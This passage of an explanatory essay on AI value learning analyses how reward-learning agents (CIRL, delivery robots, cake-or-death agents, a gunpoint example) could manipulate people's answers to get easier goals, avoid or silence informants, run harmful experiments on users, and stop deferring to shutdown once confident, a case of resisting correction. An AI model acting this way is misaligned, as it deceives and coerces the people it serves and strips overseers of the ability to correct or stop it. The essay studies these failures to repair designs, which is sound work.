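Ruth's robot already had the corrected term, which is why it asked her about the newspapers at the start. With the faulty term, it would value recycling at 0.5 and shelving at 2.6 even in futures where she had told it what she wanted. Asking would then be worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.6 − 1 = 0.13 instead of 3.7, and the robot would shelve the papers without asking. People reading a description of the robot in English would probably not notice the difference between the two terms.

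Armstrong calls this the naive problem because in later versions the agent can foresee or influence the answer. One of his readers explained why those versions can still arise after the correction. An agent that ranks its options by its present goal avoids learning a new one. But if it ranks them by the goal it will have later, and can affect which goal that is, it has a reason to pick one that is easy to achieve.

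### An exchange about a delivery robot

Armstrong (2016) followed his post about chocolate bars with a second criticism of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and its cooperative version, CIRL, in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. He called both very good ideas, but argued that any agent whose goal is specified in terms of what it learns has an incentive to manipulate its own learning. If the agent can predict and manipulate people, it can force a person to confirm that some easily maximised reward is the correct one.

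Christiano asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation of CIRL that would do this, and thought that anyone who wanted to write one would "have to really stretch" and that the result would "look kind of silly". Jessica Taylor, who comments as jessicata, objected that CIRL treats the person's true utility function as a historical fact, and asked what model Armstrong had in mind.

Armstrong answered Christiano with a variation on one of Christiano's own examples, a robot that must deliver something either to a person's home or to their office. He wrote the robot's goal as

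$$U = I_{\text{home}}\, u_{\text{home}} + I_{\text{office}}\, u_{\text{office}}, \qquad I_{\text{home}} + I_{\text{office}} = 1$$

Here $u_{\text{home}}$ rewards home delivery, $u_{\text{office}}$ rewards office delivery, and the two indicators switch one of them on. He then supposed that the trip to the office takes more energy and that the robot is penalized for using energy. He said that if $I_{\text{home}}$ means "the human says home delivery, if asked", the robot will force the human to say home delivery whenever it can.

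Neither of them put numbers on this, so suppose that a correct home delivery is worth 1, a correct office delivery is worth 0.6 after accounting for the energy used, and a wrong delivery is worth 0. The robot starts out believing that home and office are equally likely to be right. If it asks and lets the person answer freely, it makes the right delivery every time, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

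Now suppose the robot can force the person to say "home". If the designers have defined the goal as whatever the person says, the forced answer makes home delivery correct. The robot would then score 1 by delivering to the home, which is more than 0.8, so it uses force.

Suppose instead that the answer is only evidence of the person's latent preferences. A person under force says "home" regardless of what they want, so the robot learns nothing from the answer and the odds stay even. The robot can then deliver to the home for an expected value of 0.5 or to the office for 0.3. Forcing the answer is therefore worth 0.5, which is less than asking honestly is worth, so the robot asks honestly.

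The energy penalty, the odds and the robot's power over the person are the same in both calculations. The calculations differ in whether the robot's goal depends on the person's answer or the answer depends on what the person wants. Christiano told Armstrong that writing his model down formally would make it obvious that it was "a super weird model" and that more natural ones didn't have the problem. Armstrong's model has to specify exactly what it means for a human to "say home delivery". In a more natural model, Christiano said, both what the person says and what the system hears are effects of what the person wants.

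Christiano also gave a condition for telling the two kinds of model apart. A learning process is unbiased if the AI can't expect any sequence of its own actions to move its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. For a single action by the robot, this means

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, P(\text{home} \mid o, a) = P(\text{home}) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

where $o$ is the answer it hears. The starting probability of "home" is 0.5. If the robot asks honestly, that probability goes to 1 half the time and to 0 half the time, so the average is still 0.5. If it uses force and the answer defines the goal, the probability always goes to 1, and the condition fails. If the answer is only evidence, a forced "home" leaves the probability at 0.5 and the condition holds. According to Christiano, a design with a causal model passes as long as the person's values don't depend on what the AI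 does, for example because they were settled before its first action. He said that this is what people usually assume.

### One model or two

Christiano considered whether a mistaken model could cause the manipulation again. If the designers wrongly assumed that people always say what they want, even under force, the delivery robot would believe a forced "home". But it would also expect a person who prefers the office to keep saying "office" under force. It would therefore expect forcing to yield 0.8 minus the effort, which is no better than asking honestly. He concluded that manipulation could arise in only two ways. Either the designers directly specify how the AI should react to what it observes, without a model of what causes the observations, or they write a model in which the person's preferences depend on the AI's actions. He didn't think anyone would do either.

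Taylor worked through an example about heroin that Armstrong had raised. Taylor assumed that a person likes heroin with probability 0.4 and reports their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the AI administers it. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The AI expects 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 from administering heroin, and it would learn just as much from the person's report either way, so it leaves the person alone. Taylor pointed out that the AI wrongly predicts that someone who has been given heroin would probably still say they don't like it.

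She then tried to reconstruct a system that would behave as Armstrong feared. It needs two models, an accurate one called $P$ that predicts what the person will do and another called $Q$ that infers what they want from what they do. The AI scores an action $a$ by

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{w} P(w \mid a, h) \sum_{U} Q(U \mid h, a)\, U(w)$$

where $h$ is the person's response. In her example, suppose $P$ predicts that a person on heroin will certainly say they like it. By $Q$, that report raises the probability that they really do from 0.4 to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73. Administering heroin is now worth about 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 = 2.3, so the AI does it.

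The delivery robot fails in the same way if one model predicts that force will produce the answer "home" and another leads the robot to take that answer at face value.

| How the robot treats the answer | Expected value of asking | Expected value of forcing "home" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer defines the goal | 0.8 | 1 |
| The answer is evidence, and the robot knows that force determines it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
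| The answer is evidence, and the robot believes it is truthful even under force | 0.8 | 0.8 minus the effort |
| One model predicts that force works and another takes the answer at face value | 0.8 | 1 |

Taylor said that a system with these two models "looks really weird" and doesn't match the published work on CIRL. If this was what Armstrong meant, he was criticising a model that, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed as a good way to learn human values. Christiano also found it odd to have separate models, and asked why anyone who had $Q$ wouldn't plan with it too. A builder could still end up with two models by accident, by adding a better predictor of people's behaviour without changing the old rule for interpreting that behaviour.

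Armstrong replied that his model differed from Taylor's reconstruction. His AI assumes that people always act rationally, and it reconciles that assumption with its accurate predictions by attributing odd preferences to them, such as liking heroin only when someone forces it on them. He gave the example of an AI that threatens a person with a gun and tells them to report that they are perfectly happy. An AI with a sensible model of people would conclude that the person is lying, but one that assumes rationality would conclude that people like being threatened in this way. If he is right, the person's preferences can be as fixed as Taylor requires, and the fault is in a misspecified observation model.

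### What each side could conclude

The critics were right about CIRL as originally defined. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the hidden reward parameters "static" and draws them together with the starting state of the world, before either player moves. Under this definition, the robot can't change the reward by changing what the human says. The manipulation that Armstrong first described therefore needs a model that the paper doesn't contain, and Christiano and Taylor could fairly call that model unnatural.

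Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify a fault in plain inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone's morning routine learns that coffee is desirable. If it then adopts the human's reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself. The robot has learned correctly, so the fault lies in how the design uses what it learned. The fix is to give the robot the permanent goal of maximising reward for the human, whatever that reward turns out to be.

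Armstrong accepted that manipulation doesn't arise if the AI can't affect the person's values, but he replied that this is not easy to arrange and that "most things that people have proposed for value learning violate those assumptions". He was fairly sure that methods based on human approval violate them too. He said he had avoided the Bayesian approach because he had never seen a decent version of it, not because he wanted extra options. In the thread he didn't list the proposals or show where each one violates the assumptions, so his claim about "most" proposals rests on his own knowledge of the field.

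Christiano partly agreed. He thought it very difficult to specify how observations relate to preferences, and he doubted that anyone would manage it. But he considered this a different and more direct criticism, since inverse reinforcement learning researchers believe they can build good enough models. At least one of them, Hadfield-Menell, knew about the difficulty. He had talked with the commenter orthonormal about how a naive implementation goes wrong when humans are irrational, and he was planning work on a version that would weigh hypotheses about a person's reward and psychology together.

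Armstrong's post *Goal completion* describes an AI that has to fly a passenger to a space station. The designers tell it to get there quickly, but they don't mention that hard acceleration is uncomfortable and the hardest acceleration is fatal. The AI has to infer the rest of its goal by watching how humans fly. A commenter said it would be more natural to treat what people tell the AI as evidence. Armstrong agreed that this would be right with extreme computing power, but he wanted to know what less powerful agents could do. The commenter replied, "So what is the actual model here?" and said that in that case Armstrong should show that his change improves the performance of existing algorithms in practice.

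Four years later Armstrong and three researchers from DeepMind published a formal version of his side, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). The paper is about agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. They say that designers usually separate learning and maximising into different stages, so many systems are outside the scope of their results. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. "Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" is uninfluenceable. If the instruction refers to what will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write the message itself.

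In the main example, a child chooses between two careers by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Being a banker is worth 10 points if that is the right career, and being a doctor is worth 1 if that is. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother loses the child one point under either career, the child gets 9 points by asking her and only 1 by asking the father. The rule for learning from the answer is the same in both situations, so inspecting that rule alone wouldn't have revealed the fault.

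Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents, repeating the training 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared an agent that learns from whichever parent it asks with one whose goal is, by definition, the career the mother would name. In one set-up, both agents could know in advance that either parent would say "doctor". The first agent never asked. Without an answer, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, and it took the money for a nominal score of 4.9. Under the correct reward, the doctor's, it scored −0.1. The second agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

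This agent and the one in the naive cake-or-death problem both refuse to ask, but for different reasons. The cake-or-death agent never gains by asking, whatever answer it expects. On the grid, an agent that knew both parents would say "banker" could visit the father, collect the money and score 9.7, so it would ask. The grid agent avoids only answers that would leave it with a harder goal. A designer who saw only the refusal wouldn't know which fault to repair.

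The grid shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find this kind of manipulation if the goal depends on the answer. The researchers built the grid to have that dependence, so it doesn't show how many serious proposals have it too. Their more general argument supports Armstrong's side. They write that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", and that avoiding this requires designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Many designers want people to be able to correct an AI while it runs, so they may have a good reason to give up the assumption that protects CIRL.

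### A checklist for locating the fault

1. Write down the actions, the candidate goals with their probabilities, and the formula that chooses between actions. The chocolate-bar AI had no such formula, so people could only argue about what it would probably do.

2. Change the numbers. The cake-or-death agent gains nothing by asking at any odds or payoffs. The delivery robot is more sensitive, because force gains it only 0.2 over asking honestly. If force costs more than that, or if the two deliveries are worth the same, it has no reason to use it.

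3. Change the answer that the AI expects. If it asks only when it expects an easy goal, it is probably steering what it learns.

4. For each possible future, check whether the formula scores it by the goal the AI has now or by the one it will have then.

5. For each action, average the AI's probabilities for the goals over everything it might observe afterwards. If the average depends on the action, the AI can steer its goal. A constant average doesn't clear the design, though. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that will be rewarded for a white win or a black win depending on a coin toss, and that can swap the two rewards beforehand without changing which side it plays. The odds are even either way, but the agent makes the swap because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

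6. Check that the model the AI uses to predict what people will say is also the one it uses to work out what they mean.

7. Ask whether that model is true of people. The formula can be flawless and still give bad results if the designers have assumed, for example, that nobody ever speaks under pressure.

8. Look for the faulty line in the designers' own definition. If it isn't there, find out whether they would have to add it to get the system to run.

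## Repairing the design and testing it again

After finding the faulty line, the designers change something and run the case again. A good result proves little, because many changes would fix that one case. The designers still need to know whether their change removed the cause of the failure or only fixed this case.

The delivery robot from the 2016 exchange forced a person to say "home" because its goal was, by definition, whatever the person said. If the designers forbade force, the case as told would end well, but the person's answer would still decide the goal, and home delivery would still be worth more to the robot. Armstrong lists quieter ways for such an agent to get the answer it wants. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, ask leading questions, or select its examples. For instance, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person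 and to pushing someone in front of the train, though the two choices are formally similar. An agent that is supposed to generalise from simple cases could present whichever version makes the answer it favours more likely.

Each of these methods would need its own ban. If the designers instead treat the answer as evidence of what the person wants, and correctly model how tired or pressured people answer, the robot no longer gains from any of the methods, because it learns nothing from an answer it has engineered.

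A repair can be tested by keeping the suspected cause, changing everything the repair mentions, and checking whether the bad result comes back. Banning force removed only the original example, because a leading question that always produces "home" is still worth 1 to the robot, while asking honestly is worth 0.8.

### Knowing the answer before asking

The cake-or-death agent is a harder test because its first repair removed a real cause. Once the agent scored each future by the goal it would hold in that future, asking the programmer was worth 2 and not asking was worth 1.5. That calculation assumed the agent had no idea what the programmer would say.

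If the agent has worked out that the person it would ask will say "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1 point. If it doesn't ask, its goal stays half cake and half death, and three deaths are worth 1.5 points, so it causes the deaths. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated cake-or-death problem. The incentive can also favor asking. If the agent could make three cakes but cause only one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 points and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would sacrifice almost 1.5 points to get someone to say "cake".

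The trouble is that the agent knows what it would learn but doesn't act as if it had learned it. Beliefs about ordinary facts don't work like this. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's test will show a leak already believes there is a leak. More generally, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities that might replace it. This is the *conservation of expected evidence*. Armstrong demands the same of goals, for every goal $u$ and every action $a$:

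$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u))$$

Christiano's condition for the delivery robot used the same idea. An agent that meets the condition and knows the programmer will say "cake" must already be certain of the cake goal, so it makes one cake whether or not it asks. It can still learn from a question whose answer it can't predict.

### The "ultra-sophisticated" case

Armstrong then found a case that meets this condition and still goes wrong. The agent can make cakes or deaths, either three of the easier option or one of the harder option. It doesn't yet know which is easier, but it will find out before it acts. Someone reliable is about to tell it that the right goal is whichever is harder.

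If the agent doesn't hear that the right goal is the hard one, it will make three of whichever option turns out to be easy. It gives each option a 50% chance of being the right one, so this has an expected value of 1.5. If it does hear, it will learn which option is hard, conclude that this is the right one, and make one of it, for a value of 1. The agent therefore prefers not to hear, which gives it a reason to avoid or silence the speaker. If the speaker were about to say that the right goal is the easy one, the agent would strongly prefer to listen, since that would be worth 3.

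The condition doesn't catch this because the statement leaves the probability of "cake" where it was. Cakes are as likely to be hard as deaths are, so the probability is 0.5 before the statement and 0.5 after it. What changes is the probability of "cake" *given that cakes are hard*, which rises from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong's repair is to apply the condition under every fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

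If hearing the statement would rule out the death goal whenever deaths are easy, then not hearing it must rule out the death goal then too. The agent makes one of the hard thing either way, so it gains nothing by avoiding the statement.

The stronger condition also rules out the chess player from the last section, which swaps its two possible rewards before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is 1 without the swap and 0 with it. Nobody designed the condition around chess, so its success there is some evidence that it removes a cause of the failure.

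The condition holds automatically if the right goal is a hidden fact and the agent reasons about it correctly. But suppose a child thinks that taking a biscuit becomes wrong only when his mother says so. He can be sure she would say no and still take the biscuit, as long as he doesn't ask. If a design likewise makes a goal correct only when someone says it is, its builders have to add the conservation rule explicitly.

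Armstrong admits he doesn't know how to design an agent that obeys the stronger condition. The condition may be too strong to be useful, and builders may have to limit the facts it covers. An agent that obeyed it would also want to learn its values only to make better decisions. Designers might want a new agent to seek out its values more eagerly than that, but such an agent might avoid someone whose contrary opinion would make it unlearn what other people had taught it.

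### Paying an agent to change its mind

Since he couldn't build that agent, Armstrong described a cruder one that he could specify completely. He had explained the idea earlier in *Proper value learning through indifference*. Someone gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If you give £9 a day to the malaria charity on their behalf, they lose nothing by sending their own £10 to Oxfam, and they gain nothing either. An AI's designers can make the payment in utility. When an authorised signal changes the agent's goal from $u$ to $v$, its overall score becomes

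$$U = v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u) + C$$

where $C$ collects the payments from earlier changes. The second term takes away what the agent expects to earn under the new goal. The third gives it what it would have expected to earn if it had kept the old one. To make "if it had kept the old one" precise, Armstrong passes the signal through a device that has a minute chance of blocking the change for good, and the agent calculates what would happen in that event.

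In the original cake-or-death case, the payments come out as follows.

| What happens | Points under the goal it then has | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't ask and causes three deaths | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| It hears "cake" and makes one cake | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| It hears "death" and causes three deaths | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent gains nothing by steering the answer. Armstrong's proof also covers indirect methods, such as making a future goal easier to satisfy, because any gain from them would increase the amount subtracted.

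His first formula failed a test of this kind because it subtracted the old goal's expected value after the change, not the new goal's. That works in the charity example, but suppose the new goal is the same as the old one except that it scores every outcome ten points lower. The agent would behave as before, yet accepting the change would lose it ten points, so it would resist. If the new goal scored every outcome ten points higher, the agent would sacrifice almost ten points to get it. The final formula cancels the ten-point difference in both cases.

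Indifference has several drawbacks. The first is that asking is worth no more than not asking, as the table shows. If asking lowers the agent's score by even a hundredth of a point, the agent won't ask, which was the complaint about the naive version. Designers would have to add a separate reward for learning and accept some incentive to manipulate. Armstrong thinks they could at least estimate its effect precisely, because everything else is in balance.

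The agent also acts on its current goal as if that goal would never change. It will give up anything it will value tomorrow for a tiny gain in what it values today. It has no particular reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its goals, and it might build helper agents that lack one.

A reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that the method isn't really value learning, because the AI just lets people impose values on it and would let a saboteur do the same. The reply was that the AI accepts changes only through channels the designers specify, such as certain conversations with certain people, and resists all other changes. That answers the objection if the designers can describe those channels exactly, but the formula doesn't help them do so. If they choose a foolish rule for changing the goal, the AI will still follow it.

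Another reader explained why anyone would accept so many drawbacks. A goal that depends on a fact the AI can't affect would be better, but defining that fact safely would take a much more mature AI than the one being built. An input field that the programmers control is far easier to define, but the AI can affect it, and indifference is meant to remove its incentive to do so.

### Putting the goal out of reach

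The better option is what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable learning. Formally, a process $\rho$ of this kind gives each reward function $R$ a probability, after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations, that comes entirely from facts about the environment $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $\eta$ is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The agent can learn from its history which environment it is in, but that history can't alter the rule. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent should expect to end up with, on average, is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

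The example of a child who picks a career by asking one parent shows the difference. The child's rule is always to accept the answer, and only the child's beliefs about the parents vary.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
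| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the second row, the child can't push the average towards banking but can still affect the result. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", banking becomes the right career if the child asks the mother, and medicine does if the child asks the father. No fact about the world settles which is right, so the process isn't uninfluenceable.

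This matters in the researchers' grid experiment, where the mother's answer is treated as correct but a round trip to her takes two more steps than one to the father. An agent that learns from whichever parent it asks first goes to the father and expects 5.2 points. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then gets the wrong career, so it averages 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent whose goal is the mother's answer walks the extra distance and averages 5.0. The averaging condition does not rule out the first agent's choice, which saves two steps worth 0.1 points each but loses more than half of the score the second agent gets.

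When both agents knew that the mother would say "banker", the one with the riggable process, which learned by asking, still went to hear her answer before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. The other went straight to the money and scored 9.9. Going straight there is better under either reward function, but the money counted for the first agent only after it had heard the answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

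The repair is to choose a default course of action and define the goal as whatever the agent *would have learned* by following it. This works on any learning process. In the envelope example, the instruction would refer to what people would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still fill in the envelope, but it won't learn anything about its goal from its own message.

The repair removes the cause of the manipulation, because the agent can't change what would have happened without it. But the goal is now only as good as that default, so if the mother gives bad advice, the agent will follow it. The designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms a machine can apply, which the researchers set aside as a separate and difficult problem. And letting people correct the agent while it runs tends to make the process riggable again.

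### The happy person at gunpoint

All these repairs change how the agent's goal depends on its evidence, but they don't correct an observation model that makes the agent misread that evidence. For example, Armstrong's AI with the gun assumes that people are rational, so it takes a forced report of happiness as proof that they like being threatened.

Some invented numbers show why the earlier tests miss this. Suppose 60% of people truthfully report being happy when nobody interferes with them. At gunpoint, everybody reports being happy, although nobody is. Each happy person is worth 1 point.

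| What the AI assumes about reports | Value of leaving someone alone | Value of threatening them |
|---|---|---|
| People report their happiness truthfully, whatever the situation | 0.6 | 1 |
| People at gunpoint say what the gunman tells them to say | 0.6 | 0 |

The first AI threatens people, yet it passes every condition in this section. It is certain from the start that threatened people are happy, so it doesn't expect its own actions to change its beliefs about what they like. How people respond to threats is a fact about the environment, which the AI discovers but can't change. It also predicts perfectly what people will say.

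The designers could tell the AI to ignore anything said at gunpoint. That fixes this one case, but the AI may then do the same with people who are afraid of losing their jobs. To fix the cause, the designers need a model of when people's words and actions don't reflect what they want. One might hope that the AI could learn this model by watching people for long enough.

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed in 2018 that watching isn't enough. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. The AI sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both parts. Three simple pairs fit any behaviour, including whatever Ruth does with her newspapers:

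| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly irrational and always does what she least wants |
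| Does what Ruth does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from pure habit |

More observation can't show which of the three pairs is correct. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all three pairs still fit equally well. This is worse than the ordinary ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where doubling every reward, for example, leaves Ruth's preferences in the same order. The three pairs differ on whether she has any preferences. Without further assumptions, whatever the AI does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

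When several explanations fit the data, people usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits Ruth must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour. Each pair in the table needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so in any reasonable programming language, all three are close to the simplest possible explanations.

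Suppose someone nevertheless finds a sensible account, in which Ruth wants her papers and sometimes forgets about them. A second account reverses the sign of her reward and has her planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given. This gives exactly the same behaviour and is almost as simple, but an AI that accepted this second account would try to deprive Ruth of what she wants.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible account is much more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify how strong every bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, though people disagree about this across cultures and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. They present this as a conjecture, but the sign reversal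 doesn't depend on it and is enough to show that we can't identify the right account by its simplicity.

The AI therefore needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's wants or rationality that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. For the person at gunpoint, the designers might assume that what people say under threat is a poor guide to what they want. This assumption also covers the frightened employee, so it is a better repair than a rule about guns.

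The result doesn't show how many such assumptions a value learner needs, but Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few would be enough if the AI had plenty of data. They mention a promising first attempt in which the planner starts out rational apart from random errors, then adjusts to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. A critic who cites the theorem against a design should first check that the design relies only on behaviour and simplicity.

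### Deferring until it knows enough

If designers can't be sure of their observation model, they might at least keep the AI unsure of its goal, so that it lets people stop it. Supporters of assistance games have often cited this as an advantage of the approach. Critics reply that the AI will defer only until it thinks it has learned enough, an objection known as *fully updated deference*.

The original example is in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. An AI gives equal probability to three candidate goals and begins to pursue the first. It sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that the first goal must be wrong, which leaves the other two at one half each. It believes that the programmers know which is right and would pursue it reasonably well by themselves. No single outcome is good under both goals. The AI will then prefer to shut down if

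$$\tfrac{1}{2} U_2(m) + \tfrac{1}{2} U_3(m) < \tfrac{1}{2} U_2(v_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} U_3(v_3)$$

where $m$ is the best compromise it could achieve, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are what people would achieve in the worlds where the second or third goal is right. If the compromise scores 40 under either goal and people would reach 60 under the right one, the AI shuts down.

But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If this would score 90, it has no reason to let the programmers reach the switch. This holds even before it has finished learning, as long as it expects to learn which goal is right.

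Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people doesn't help. It deferred to people only because it thought their actions depend on the right goal, which would let it learn by watching them. If no observation could resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the remaining goals and behave as though it had one fixed goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. It opens with an imagined AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. Its designers' mistake was the paperclip goal, which the AI doesn't doubt, so it might ask people about colours for years without considering whether they want the paperclips.

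Defenders of assistance games have a good answer to part of this. If the AI's candidate goals include the right one and its observation model is correct, then it will know what people want by the time it stops deferring to them. Not deferring can then be right, just as parents who care about their toddler won't oblige if it wishes them dead in a rage. The AI would also have good reason to learn thoroughly. If it had billions of years in which to act, taking a thousand years to settle one question would be worthwhile even for a small chance of a much better result. On this view, the AI in Arbital's example goes wrong because its designers gave people's true goal a probability of zero, which would ruin almost any value learner.

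The critics can accept all of this, because that mistake is why they wanted the AI to defer. A more capable AI will make fewer errors about ordinary facts, but its designers' assumptions determine what it counts as an error about values.

Ruth's robot shows how this happens. In the designers' model, she is six times as likely to move a newspaper to the shelf if she wants the papers as if she doesn't. Suppose she actually moves them just as often either way, because she likes to wipe the table. After she has done it five evenings running, the robot puts the odds that she wants the papers at about 3,300 to 1. Ruth now tells it to throw them out. The designers allowed for slips of the tongue, so in their model she would say this 5% of the time if she wanted the papers and 95% of the time if she didn't. The odds fall to about 175 to 1, and the robot keeps shelving the papers. With the values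 used earlier, she has to tell it three times before it goes back to asking. If the designers had known about the wiping, the robot would have learned nothing from the five evenings about whether she wanted the papers, and it would have obeyed her first instruction.

Some defenders reply more modestly that AIs may not reach this point for a long time. Another researcher, recounting a conversation with Russell, reports that he believes cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that people always have a good enough model of themselves to work from. Designers can also include many kinds of evidence, so that a single wrong number does less damage. It is hard to see how an AI that listens to what people say could miss that they don't want to be murdered, but this is less reassuring about subtler wants. An AI that no longer accepts shutdown leaves little room for mistakes about those.

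Laidlaw and colleagues' 2025 Minecraft assistant weakened the practical objection that nobody could handle probabilities over a realistic number of goals. Such an assistant still depends on its designers' model of how people behave.

Uncertainty about the goal therefore fixes a design in which the AI would otherwise act too soon on a guess, because it gives the AI a reason to ask and wait. But the AI uses its observation model to decide when it has waited long enough, so uncertainty about the goal doesn't fix the design if that model is wrong.

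### Harm while still learning

Even a value learner that would eventually get everything right has to act before then, and it may harm people in order to learn. Suppose Ruth's robot can't ask her anything but can bin a newspaper and watch how she reacts. At the start, binning has an expected value of 0.5 and shelving has 2.6. But if her reaction reveals what she wants, the robot can expect 4.7 on every later evening. Over ten evenings, binning first is worth 0.5 + 9 × 4.7 = 42.8, and shelving every time is worth 26. So the robot bins a paper as an experiment, even though there is a 30% chance that she wanted it.

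If the robot can ask a question for a one-point penalty, asking first is worth 3.7 + 9 × 4.7 = 46 points, and the robot no longer prefers the experiment. It prefers the experiment again if the penalty for interrupting someone exceeds 4.2 points. If the designer only forbids experiments with newspapers, the same problem will occur with theatre programmes. Reducing the penalty for questions and assigning realistic values to irreversible losses are both more effective than such a ban.

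A more general proposal is to have the AI learn as much as it can from books, films and the internet before it deals with anyone. It would then start with a good idea of what hurts people and be careful where it was still unsure. One person who suggested this estimated about an 80% chance that it would prevent significant harm once the AI began dealing with people, not counting other dangers from a very capable AI.

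This seems a strong reply for harms that almost everybody recognises. A robot shouldn't need to experiment to find out that people dislike being injured, because it can learn this from what people have written. Texts are less help with Ruth's newspapers, because the robot can learn from them that some people keep old papers but not whether she does. The robot also needs a separate observation model to interpret texts correctly, since a novel can contain murders that its author doesn't recommend.

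A critic also pointed out that the AI doesn't yet have the values it is supposed to learn by reading. If it is already powerful, it could act on whatever goals it has before it finishes reading. The proposed answer is to give a weak system rough values first, then allow it more power and more contact with people as its understanding improves. That limits the harm as long as abilities grow gradually, but a sudden jump could leave a powerful system with only the rough values.

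## Answering the objection that no competent designer would build it

Many people agree that the AI in a failure case behaves terribly, but say the critic gave it a goal no sensible engineer would choose. They conclude that we can learn nothing from the case about the AI that sensible engineers will build. If they are right, finding and repairing the faults in such designs is a waste of time.

### Tiny smiling faces

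Bill Hibbard made an early version of this objection when defending his 2001 proposal for a machine that maximises human happiness. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers trained a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then gave a superintelligent AI the goal of producing whatever the network classified as a smile. The network might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, in which case an AI that could build things molecule by molecule might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Yudkowsky added that the AI would seem to work well during development and fail only after it became more intelligent than its programmers.

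Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) quotes Hibbard's 2006 answer that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore found Hibbard's answer quite reasonable.

But the AI can know that the pictures aren't people and still choose them, because it chooses by score, and the network that scores its results is separate from its knowledge of the world. Suppose the network works well and rates a smiling person at 0.99 and a tiny picture at 0.01. If a picture weighs a milligram, the matter in a 70-kilogram person is enough for 70 million pictures, which score 700,000 points in total. For the person to be the better choice, the network would have to rate each picture below about 0.000000014.

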